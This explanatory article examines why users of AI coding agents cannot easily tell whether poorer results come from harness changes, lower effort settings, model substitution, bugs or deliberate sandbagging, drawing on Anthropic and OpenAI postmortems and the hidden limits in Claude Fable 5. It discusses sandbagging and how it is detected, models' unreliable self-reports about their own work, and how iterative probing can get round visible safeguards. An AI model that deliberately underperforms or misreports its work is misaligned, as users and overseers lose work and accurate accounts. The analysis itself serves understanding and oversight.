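# Sandbagging and unreliable self-reports in AI coding models: why users cannot easily tell when effort has been reduced

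## What can change between a coding model and the person using it?

Coding models are large language models that write and edit software. Programmers often use them through coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can read a codebase, run its tests and change its files with little supervision. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from five such agents in six months.

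Users of AI coding tools regularly complain that quality has dropped, and they usually blame the model. The model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. But results can also disappoint users because the toolmaker has changed the software around the model, the developer has restricted the model, or a different model has answered. Asking the model seldom reveals the cause, because its self-reports, or statements about its own work, identity, settings or effort, come from the same process as the rest of its output.

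Suppose a programmer types "fix this failing test" and presses enter.

### Before the request leaves the user's machine

The programmer's four-word message goes first to the harness, the software around the model in a coding tool, including its system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), memory handling, tools and default settings. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide from Anthropic (Hallie, 2026), explains that Claude Code combines the message with the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the project's own instruction file, the conversation so far and any files in use, and sends everything as one request. The model therefore receives far more text than the programmer typed.

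The toolmaker can change almost any part of that document, and often does. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week across five open-source harnesses. Their example session, in a harness called Qwen Code, includes a notice that an update was installed automatically. Users can also edit the project instructions, and some stay on an older version when a new one disappoints them. But unless they see such a notice, a change to the harness looks to them like a change to the model.

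How much the harness matters depends on how hard the task strains it. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model and tasks fixed and changed only how the harness managed the work. One version supplied the whole conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the work stalled or repeated itself. With room for only 20,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), the second version raised the mean share of failing tests fixed from 28% to 49%, and complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169 tasks.

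Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three production harnesses as they ship and found no consistent winner. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. Particular pairings were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points on the larger set of tasks. This gap coincided with answers being cut off at the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. So a harness probably makes little difference to quality until something in it breaks or reaches a limit. It has a larger effect on token use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, measured up to a 40-fold difference between harnesses in tokens per solved task, while pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, so a user may notice their usage allowance shrinking before they notice worse code.

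The user or the product also chooses an effort setting, which is sent with the prompt and controls how much reasoning and work the model puts into a request. Anthropic trains its Claude models to behave differently at each level, as Hallie explains, so the setting also affects the answer. At low levels, Claude reads fewer files, verifies less and returns to the user sooner. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and warns that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, when set to low in long agent prompts, is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. With the failing test, the model might make an edit without running the tests again.

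The name of an effort level does not stand for a fixed amount of work, and a user who has never changed the setting sees at most that name in a menu. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a program that leaves the setting out drops one level when it moves to the newer model. The same level produces different amounts of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI's defaults also vary by model. The reseller OpenRouter offers many providers' models through one interface, and its *Reasoning tokens* describes how it converts a single reasoning setting to suit each of them.

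### On the provider's side

Once the request arrives, it may pass through safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers for misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes such monitoring as one of the most common safeguards, along with training the model to refuse. The developer decides what the classifiers look for. A failing test in security software might look enough like an attack to trigger a classifier.

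The developer also chooses what happens then. The user may get a refusal, which they can at least recognize. The developer may instead hand the request to another model, usually a less capable one, with or without telling the user. It can also keep the same model and silently limit its work. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions that early safeguards on AI development in Claude Fable 5 worked this way.

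A router then directs the request to a particular model on particular machines, and the model that answers can differ from the one the user is billed for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies model substitution, which is serving a different or altered model under the name of the one the user chose. The substitute could be a smaller model from the same family, a variant with extra training, or a model from another family. The obvious motive for a developer or reseller is to save money, but a provider under heavy load may also reroute requests to a less busy variant without intending to deceive anyone.

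The swap can also be partial. If a provider sends each request to the right model with probability *p* and to a cheaper one otherwise, the user receives a mixture:

P_mixed(y|x) = p · P_spec(y|x) + (1 − p) · P_alt(y|x)

Here P(y|x) is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*, "spec" marks the model the user chose, and "alt" marks the substitute. A coding agent makes a new call to the model at every step. If it makes ten calls to fix one test, and each independently has a probability *p* = 0.8 of going to the chosen model, the chance that the substitute handles at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The user would see the quality vary while the model's name stayed the same. Cai and colleagues built this scenario to test detection methods, so it isn't evidence of how many providers do this, only that a provider could.

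A model's answer depends on its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. The server splits the text into tokens, converts each to an integer and runs the integers through the weights to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Nothing the user types alters the weights, but the developer can replace them with a new version. Whoever hosts the model can also quantize it, which means storing its numbers at lower precision. This makes the model cheaper to run but sometimes lowers the quality of its answers. A quantized model keeps much of its ability, and the user sees no sign of the change.

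The serving hardware and its software have other settings that affect the output. One controls how randomly the model chooses each token. None of the three harnesses that Liu and Han tested sends a value for it, so the provider's default applies, and a new default would reach users with no change to the tool or the weights. Another setting caps the length of the output. OpenAI warns that reasoning alone can use up the cap, so the customer can be charged without receiving a visible answer. A programmer calling the model directly finds the status "incomplete" in the response, but what a coding tool's user sees depends on how the harness handles that status.

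### What comes back

Before it edits anything, the model usually writes reasoning text, which is intermediate text produced before or between its actions. The user often gets only a summary of it or nothing. OpenAI withholds its models' raw reasoning text but offers an optional summary and a token count. In a sample response from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (86%) are reasoning, which the customer pays for but cannot read.

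The developer and the toolmaker also control whether the model gets its earlier reasoning back on the next turn. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 dropped it by default, and GPT-5.6 keeps it. Without that reasoning, a model can keep working but has no record of why it made an edit. The user may notice repetition or forgetfulness, as happened in one of the Claude Code faults that Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes.

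The model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command or to read or edit a file. The harness carries out each call and adds the result to the history it sends back to the model. To fix the failing test, the model should run it, read the relevant source file, make the edit and run the test again. The toolmaker decides which tools exist and how much of a long result the model receives. Within those limits, the model chooses which calls to make, and it makes fewer at lower effort.

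Tool calls are the part of the process users can inspect best. A session log shows whether a test ran after an edit, but if it didn't, the log doesn't show why. The cause could be the effort setting, a line in the system prompt or the model's own behavior.

The model ends with a summary, which may say that the test now passes. It generates this summary token by token, like the rest of its output, even though the result looks like a record of the session. The summary's length depends partly on the effort setting and the system prompt, so a short one is weak evidence that the model did little work. A confident summary doesn't prove that the work is good either. In experiments by AISI, models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked.

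### Why providers have a reason to economise

More reasoning usually improves the result because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A written guess about the bug gives the model something to check against the source file, and a second test run can expose a bad first edit. Anthropic states the general rule as "the longer the model thinks, the better the output". Each token also requires another pass through the model's weights. In an illustration by Hallie, the same prompt uses roughly seven times more tokens at high effort.

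However, Anthropic says that the max effort level often brings only a small gain over the level below it, and that it led an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, to overthink some tasks. If a provider lowers the default effort level, users may get the same fix for an easy bug sooner.

Whether a provider gains financially from reducing reasoning depends on how the customer is billed. When the customer pays by the token, long reasoning brings the provider revenue as well as cost. A subscriber on a flat fee brings in the same money either way, and the provider can use any computing it saves to serve someone else. Usage limits give the subscriber a reason to save computing too, since they may prefer a lower setting to reaching the limit. Anthropic describes its choice of default in Claude Code as a balance between quality, delay and those limits. Substitution and quantization save the provider money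 under both kinds of billing, because the customer is still charged for the named model when a cheaper model or version is running.

### Sandbagging and what resembles it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines sandbagging as performing below one's capabilities on evaluations, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. That definition suits safety testing, where the worry is that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. Ordinary coding work is not an evaluation, so the term has to cover any deliberate underperformance there. Saying that a model sandbagged requires evidence that it could have done better and that it held back.

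A lower effort setting is not sandbagging, because the model is doing less at the request of the user or the product, as intended. Faults don't count either, because they are unintentional. A bug that deletes earlier reasoning, for example, will make a capable model forgetful whatever the model's own tendencies. A developer's restriction is deliberate, but it serves the company's purpose rather than the model's. This distinction is less clear when the company trains the restriction into the weights, because the model itself then produces the weaker answer, even though the decision came from outside. A model that lacks the ability to do a task is not sandbagging when it fails, because it is not holding anything back.

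Hallie's rule of thumb is to raise the effort if Claude skipped a file or did not run the tests, and to choose a larger model if Claude had the relevant material and clearly tried but still failed. This is a sensible way to tell effort from ability, but it doesn't cover faults, restrictions or sandbagging, any of which could also explain a skipped test.

Multiple-choice tests can give stronger evidence that poor performance is deliberate. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses a method from clinical neuropsychology. A person who does not know the answers to four-option questions will get about 25% right by guessing, so a person who scores far below 25% must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. The method can miss deliberate underperformance, because small models instructed to underperform tended to choose particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. For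 code patches, there is no known chance score for fixing a failing test, and a bad patch from a model that cannot find the bug may be identical to one from a model that can.

The user can run the request again, and a success on the second attempt would suggest that the model had the ability, but it would reveal little about why the first attempt failed. When Liu and Han reran unchanged setups on their 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of the outcomes flipped, or about six tasks. AISI found that automated monitors sometimes struggled to distinguish deliberate underperformance from honest mistakes. Models make more honest mistakes on harder tasks, where users most want to know whether the model reduced its effort.

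Of the causes below, only an open refusal rules out a weak patch.

| Cause | Weak patch? | Other signs the user might see |
|---|---|---|
| Harness change or fault | Yes | Update notice, repetition, faster use of the allowance |
| Lower effort setting | Yes | A label in the tool, fewer files read, fewer checks |
| Open refusal after a safety check | No, the work stops | A message |
| Developer's silent restriction | Yes | None |
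| Fallback | Yes | A notice, if the provider gives one |
| Model substitution | Yes | None, since the chosen name stays on screen |
| Quantization | Sometimes | None |
| Output cut off at a limit | Yes | An answer that breaks off |
| Sandbagging | Yes | Possibly a trace in the reasoning text, where the user can read it |
| Lack of ability | Yes | Files read and tests run, but still no fix |
| Chance variation between runs | Yes | A different result on a rerun |

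## Why have coding tools become worse after release?

In the best-documented cases, a coding tool got worse because its maker changed or broke something around the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have each investigated waves of complaints about their coding agents. Between them, they found a lower default effort setting, bugs in the harness, a badly judged line in a system prompt and errors on the servers. Neither reported that a weaker model had replaced the one users chose. Both companies were investigating themselves, and outsiders can check only parts of their accounts.

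### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described heavy users who found that it ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work. On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem that traced the complaints to three separate changes. These changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not Anthropic's API, which programmers use to call the models directly.

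Claude Opus 4.6 was released in Claude Code in February with a default effort of high, and some users found that it thought for so long that the interface appeared to freeze. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its internal tests gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter delays on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anyone who kept the default got less work from the same model until April 7, when Anthropic reversed the change and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

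On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to trim old reasoning text from sessions that had been idle. A bug made Claude Code also trim it on every later turn, until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The last change came on April 16, with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, a model that Anthropic describes as verbose. Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the new instruction for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. Because the 3% comes from a single evaluation, it doesn't measure how much worse everyday work became.

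Anthropic does not explain why a limit on length would hurt the code. The limit probably cut the model's working notes as well as unnecessary text. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who found the brevity instructions still in the prompt after their removal was announced and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ treats the improvement this user saw as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's opinion of their own workaround is weak evidence.

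The dates show how the three changes overlapped.

| Dates in 2026 | Active problem | Models |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 26 | Medium default effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| March 26 to April 7 | Medium default effort, and the reasoning bug in sessions left idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 7 to 10 | Reasoning bug | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 10 to 16 | None of the three, once the user had installed the fix | |
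| April 16 to 20 | Length limits in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Two programmers could easily have disagreed about whether the tool had become worse. In early April, someone who chose high effort and worked in short sessions would have encountered neither problem, while someone who kept the default and returned to a session after a long break would have encountered both. A week later, the tool might have seemed fine to both programmers, then worse again after the April 16 release. Anthropic says that the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation", and that its staff could not at first easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

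The three changes may not account for every complaint. Stella Laurenzo analyzed session logs and dated the start of the decline to late February, before any of the three. Earlier that month, Anthropic had made adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn, the default for Opus 4.6. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News that this tends to work better than a fixed budget. But when he read five transcripts from a dissatisfied user, he found that the model had written no reasoning text on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of packages, even though Claude Code had requested high effort every time. The turns with deep reasoning were correct.

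Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and said his team was investigating. This explanation involves the model's own behavior more directly than the causes in the postmortem do, because the model skipped the reasoning. But five transcripts are too few to show how often that happened, and misjudging how much reasoning a question needs is not sandbagging.

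### How the reasoning bug worked

Claude Code normally includes the model's earlier reasoning in the history it sends with every request. Anthropic uses prompt caching, which means its servers store the input they have already processed and reuse it. This is cheaper and faster than processing the whole history again. After a period of inactivity, the servers delete the stored copy to make room for others.

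The trimming was meant to help users who returned to a session after a break. According to Anthropic, it went wrong as follows:

1. The user leaves a session idle for more than an hour. The stored copy has gone, so the servers must process the whole history afresh.
2. To make that request smaller, Claude Code tells the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning and discard the rest. It should do this once and then go back to sending the full reasoning history.
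3. Because of the bug, Claude Code repeats the instruction with every request until the session ends. Each new block of reasoning pushes out the one before it.
4. If the user sends a message while the model is in the middle of using a tool, that message starts a new turn. The model then loses even the reasoning behind the work in progress.

Suppose the model works out that a test fails because the program reads a date in the wrong time zone, so it corrects the program and leaves the test alone. The edit stays in the history, but the explanation for it disappears. A few turns later, the model finds a change to the date code with no stated purpose, and it might investigate the same question again or undo the edit. Users reported such forgetfulness and repetition, along with odd choices of tool.

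The bug also made the servers process more text from scratch, because requests with their reasoning discarded no longer matched the stored copy. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out faster than expected. InfoQ reports that Cherny described on Hacker News the extreme case the trimming was supposed to help with, in which a user returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens and the next message alone uses up a significant part of their allowance.

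### Server faults in August and September 2025

Seven months before the Claude Code postmortem, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced a decline in quality to three server bugs that overlapped in late August 2025.

The earliest problem was a routing error. From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the answers were worse. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load between servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

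About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of requests affected was much smaller, because each user sends many requests. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests would probably go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others got none, and their reports contradicted each other.

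Another problem began on August 25, when a faulty configuration caused servers to occasionally give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers, and obvious syntax errors appeared in some code. This lasted until August 28 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and until September 2 for Sonnet 4.

The remaining bug affected how the servers choose each token. A model runs across many chips, which must all use the same ranking of the most probable next tokens. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the ranking. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code for the chips) had converted other parts to 32-bit, so different parts could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In August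 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the cause and took the workaround out.

That exposed a deeper fault, which the workaround had been hiding. To save time, the servers used an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, and it returned completely wrong results for some models and batch sizes. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug came and went depending on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. Its engineers switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Nobody had decided to lower the model's precision, although a user might have described the result as a quantized model.

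Anthropic closed the case and published its explanation on September 17, 43 days after the routing error began, according to its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, drew attention to an earlier notice that Opus 4.1 had been impaired for 56.5 hours. He found the notice notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, though the users were right in this case.

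### OpenAI's search for a cause in Codex

OpenAI's investigation that autumn had a less clear-cut result. Complaints about Codex increased around the release of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a developer recalled writing more than 300,000 lines of solid code with the tool in August. Over a month later, the developer could not isolate one persistent bug.

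The Codex team assigned a group of engineers to think up possible causes and test them one at a time. A new feedback command let them trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and they worked through more than 100 reports a day. They also removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. Writing for the team, Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. The team had found several smaller ones:

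- Some older hardware performed slightly worse in tests. The team had also modelled which conditions went with users leaving, and that analysis gave some support to the finding. OpenAI stopped using the hardware.
- A bug in token selection sometimes made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
- When the model failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which is risky if something interrupts it halfway.
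- Compaction was becoming more common. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it and start again from the summary. In OpenAI's tests, performance fell with each compaction in a session.

Compaction is an unusual cause because it can lower quality without any new fault in the software. People who trust a tool may give it longer jobs, which lead to more compaction. The developer with 300,000 lines of new code could have run into this, since a big project fills the context window sooner. But according to the same post, GPT-5 did better inside other companies' agents than in Codex. If that is accurate, project size can't be the whole explanation, and OpenAI's harness becomes a more likely cause.

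The team also ruled out two months of prompt changes and the web search feature as causes of the worse results. They reviewed over 100 code changes to the API and found two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools, which they concluded made no difference.

They missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced it to a security measure that shipped on October 1, 2025. When Codex started other programs, such as Python or a build system, it no longer passed on the settings that specify where to find their software libraries. Fitch explains that the programs often gave no clear error but loaded a different library, and performance collapsed. He reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with benchmarks and instructions for reproducing it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. By then the fault had been in released versions for about 100 days, and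 OpenAI's investigation had ended.

### Why the companies' own checks missed the problems

The Claude Code reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and typical tests are never idle that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One, on message queuing, ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so it was missed even in tests of the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

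Anthropic later tested whether its automated reviewer could have caught the bug by giving it the faulty code changes. The reviewer found the bug using Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code repositories, but did not find it using Opus 4.6. The bug arose from how Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature worked together, so a reviewer with only one repository might have missed it.

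In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong token in the middle of a task may confuse the user for a few minutes, but the finished code may still pass its test. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the failures directly.

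Lower effort is especially easy to miss on simple tasks. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) gave one mid-tier model a piece of code with eight planted faults and, separately, a set of ten maths and counting problems. The model did each task three times at each effort level (low, medium and high) and got full marks every time. The only difference he found was time, with high effort taking about 50% longer than low effort on the code. Saxton points out that 18 runs on two small tasks can't show what happens on long, hard work. They do show how a test suite of manageable problems could miss an effort cut that users with harder problems would notice.

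OpenAI's evaluations had a similar gap. Its engineers tested every version of the Codex command-line tool from 0.40 onwards, including those with the fault Fitch identified, but did not report that fault. Perhaps the test machines did not depend on the library settings that some developers' machines need.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live servers. These would have helped little in spring 2026, when the servers were working normally and the problem was in the harness. This time, Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence. OpenAI had already moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers during the Codex investigation.

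### What Anthropic told its users

Anthropic did announce the effort cut. It says that a dialog inside Claude Code explained the change, and Cherny adds that the dialog let people opt out and that the tool displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. According to Nolan, a spokesperson also said that the changelog listed the change. Nolan still described the change as made "quietly", and many users complained that the company had not drawn attention to it. One user replied to Cherny that they learned of the new default only when output quality "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day of work.

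Both sides can be right, because people dismiss dialogs without reading them. Anthropic later added startup notices and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. Some may have been content with faster answers, while others may never have connected the effort setting with the poor code they were getting. Nolan notes that people on the Pro plan who used Cowork or the desktop version of Claude could not change the default at the time.

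Claude Code had also begun to hide reasoning text by default, which removed one way to notice a change. Cherny said that this affected only the display, not the model's reasoning, and that most people didn't look at the text anyway. Users could switch summaries back on, but for those who had read the reasoning to catch mistakes early, the tool became harder to supervise in the same period that it became less reliable. The missing text also confused people who studied their saved sessions, where hidden reasoning can look the same as no reasoning.

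The length limits got less publicity. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) has more than 30 entries for the main release of April 16, including one as minor as a new way to sort a menu, but none mentions the limits. A commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that changing the system prompt after publishing benchmarks with an older one "feels deceptive". The complaint has some merit even if nobody meant to deceive, because a benchmark measures a model together with its instructions.

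In July 2026 another unannounced change, this time to the tool Claude Code uses to ask users questions, drew complaints. Unanswered questions were holding up long jobs, so Thariq, the engineer responsible for the tool, changed how it behaved. He later apologised and wrote that the change should have been optional and listed in the changelog. The change was unrelated to effort, but it meant that even users who read every release note could not be sure they knew what had changed.

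### Was Anthropic saving computing power?

Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose because it was short of computing power. Nolan sets out circumstantial evidence for this: demand had soared, Anthropic had announced fewer large data-centre deals than some rivals, and it had recently had outages and tightened usage limits at peak hours. OpenAI's revenue chief also called Anthropic's failure to secure enough capacity a "strategic misstep" in an internal memo, although a competitor has an interest in saying so.

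Anthropic denied the accusation, writing in the April postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models". In 2025 it had specifically ruled out reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that the company also said the effort change was unrelated to limited computing power or to Mythos, a larger model it was then testing. InfoQ reports that Anthropic acknowledged to Fortune that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry".

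Whether Anthropic's denial is true depends on what "our models" means. It is true of the model's weights and the API, which did not change. It is harder to apply to Claude Code, the product subscribers were paying for and complaining about, because Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort there after its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence. The denial also doesn't settle what Anthropic might do for other reasons. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with limits on some requests, and Fortune (2026) reported that users could not see these limits.

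The evidence about motive is mixed. If they had worked as planned, all three changes of spring 2026 would have reduced the amount of text the models had to process or write. Anthropic says it wanted shorter delays and lower costs for users. A commenter quoted by InfoQ called latency "a convenient excuse" for cutting the cost of idle sessions. Flat-fee subscriptions make the two aims hard to separate. The reasoning bug made the servers do extra work, which counts against a deliberate scheme. Two of the 2025 server bugs also involved code meant to make the models run faster. In both episodes, the damage often came from attempts to be more efficient, whether or not Anthropic was short of resources.

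Axios mentions another possible explanation, that users had grown used to tools that once felt magical and had started to notice their flaws. That may have added to the complaints, but Anthropic's own findings show that it isn't the full explanation. When the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude about the decline, it described reduced thinking "across all surfaces including claude.ai". Anthropic's postmortem later named only Claude Code, the Agent SDK and Cowork.

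Another claim, made in August 2026, was that Claude Code was testing reduced effort on some users. It remains unconfirmed. A user who recorded the requests leaving their machine could show whether the tool was requesting less effort than the menu displayed, but those requests would not reveal a reduction made on Anthropic's servers. Differences between users would not by themselves prove a secret test, because Anthropic promised in April to introduce changes gradually, which also gives some users a new version before others.

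## Has a developer deliberately weakened a model without telling the user?

Yes, there is one documented case. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with limits on how well it could help people build frontier language models, and chose not to tell users when a limit was active. Anthropic intended the weaker answers, unlike the problems with Claude Code that spring, which were side effects of other goals. It disclosed the policy in one section of the model's system card, a 319-page report on its tests and safeguards. Within about two days, it apologised and announced a visible fallback instead.

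### What the first system card said

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners because of the harm it could do in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic relied on classifiers to make Fable 5 safe enough for everyone else. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed the subjects the classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). It said flagged requests would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and promised to tell users every time this happened.

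One more subject, requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", appeared only in section 1.5 of the system card. The section's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that feed a model text during its main training), the infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests under its own name and without any fallback, but less effectively. The card stated that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic rewrote the section on June 11, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, reproduces the first version in full.

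Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent average traffic, the limits would have applied to 30% of their requests. AI companies probably send far more than average, which would make the share smaller. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), a blog post that drew attention to the policy on release day, misreports the figure as 0.03% of developers.

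### How a hidden limit can work

The card named three methods as examples and did not say which of them Fable 5 used.

The simplest method is prompt modification, in which software on the server adds to or rewrites the user's request before it reaches the model. For instance, the software could insert an instruction to keep the advice general, while the user's screen still shows only the original message.

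Steering vectors act on the model while it runs. Each layer of a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on to the next layer. Researchers can take the average activations for two contrasting kinds of text, such as expert code and clumsy code, and subtract one from the other. The result is a direction, or vector, that roughly corresponds to the contrast. Adding a multiple of it during a request pushes the output one way or the other:

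h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the activations at some layer, *v* is the steering vector, and *α* sets the strength and direction of the steering. At *α* = 0 the model behaves normally, so the provider can apply the effect to one request and not to the next.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is extra training that typically freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, whereas ordinary fine-tuning may adjust all the weights. In a common version, a table of weights *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 8 columns wide and *A* is 8 rows deep, the add-on holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A provider could use mediocre answers about AI training to train such an add-on, then attach it only to flagged requests. The card stressed that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model, but a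 model with such an add-on is an altered model under the name the user chose, so it fits the definition of model substitution.

Steering and PEFT add no text to the conversation, so if the user asked what had happened, the model would have no instruction to report.

### The limits that Anthropic announced

The announced safeguards restricted much more work than the hidden ones. Anthropic said the announced ones triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had deliberately made them cautious.

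They also measurably affected coding. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 working alone. The fallback therefore removed more than two-thirds of Fable 5's lead over the older model. Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the central task.

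A programmer who triggers one of these safeguards gets worse answers, possibly much worse, but knows which ones came from Opus 4.8 and can discount them, rephrase the request or use another company's model. Users were not told when the hidden limits affected their answers.

### Anthropic's case for limiting the model

In the first system card, Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting work on frontier models. It feared that Claude would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was still uncertain how severe this risk was. It also wanted to enforce its terms of service, which already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit can also restrain companies that don't intend to follow those terms.

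Both reasons have weak points. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls the consumer terms "absurdly broad" because they mention developing or training any machine-learning model. If that is the rule, the classifier's designers decide who is affected in practice. As for the risk, according to the same system card, Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers, and AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. A model can still be a real help to a rival without meeting either standard, but these findings make the danger look less urgent.

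### Anthropic's case for hiding the limits

Anthropic explained the secrecy only when ending it, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

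The argument for hiding blocks is that notices help people evade them. If a rival's engineer asks for help with a training system and is told the request has been blocked, the engineer can keep rewording it and use the notices to tell whether each new version is still blocked. Software can do this thousands of times. The essay mentions boundary-point jailbreaking, a technique published by AISI for getting round a model's safeguards, which evolves a prompt according to whether a classifier flags it. To withstand this, the developer has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. If the only sign of a block is a slightly worse answer, the engineer has to judge the quality of each answer, which is slow and uncertain. The developer can then limit blocking more closely to the work it wants to stop.

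This is a real advantage that would have spared some innocent users. But outsiders could not check the claim about false positives, because nobody affected could report one. The essay also raises the question of why, if silence works so well, Anthropic did not use it for cyberattacks, where the stakes seem higher.

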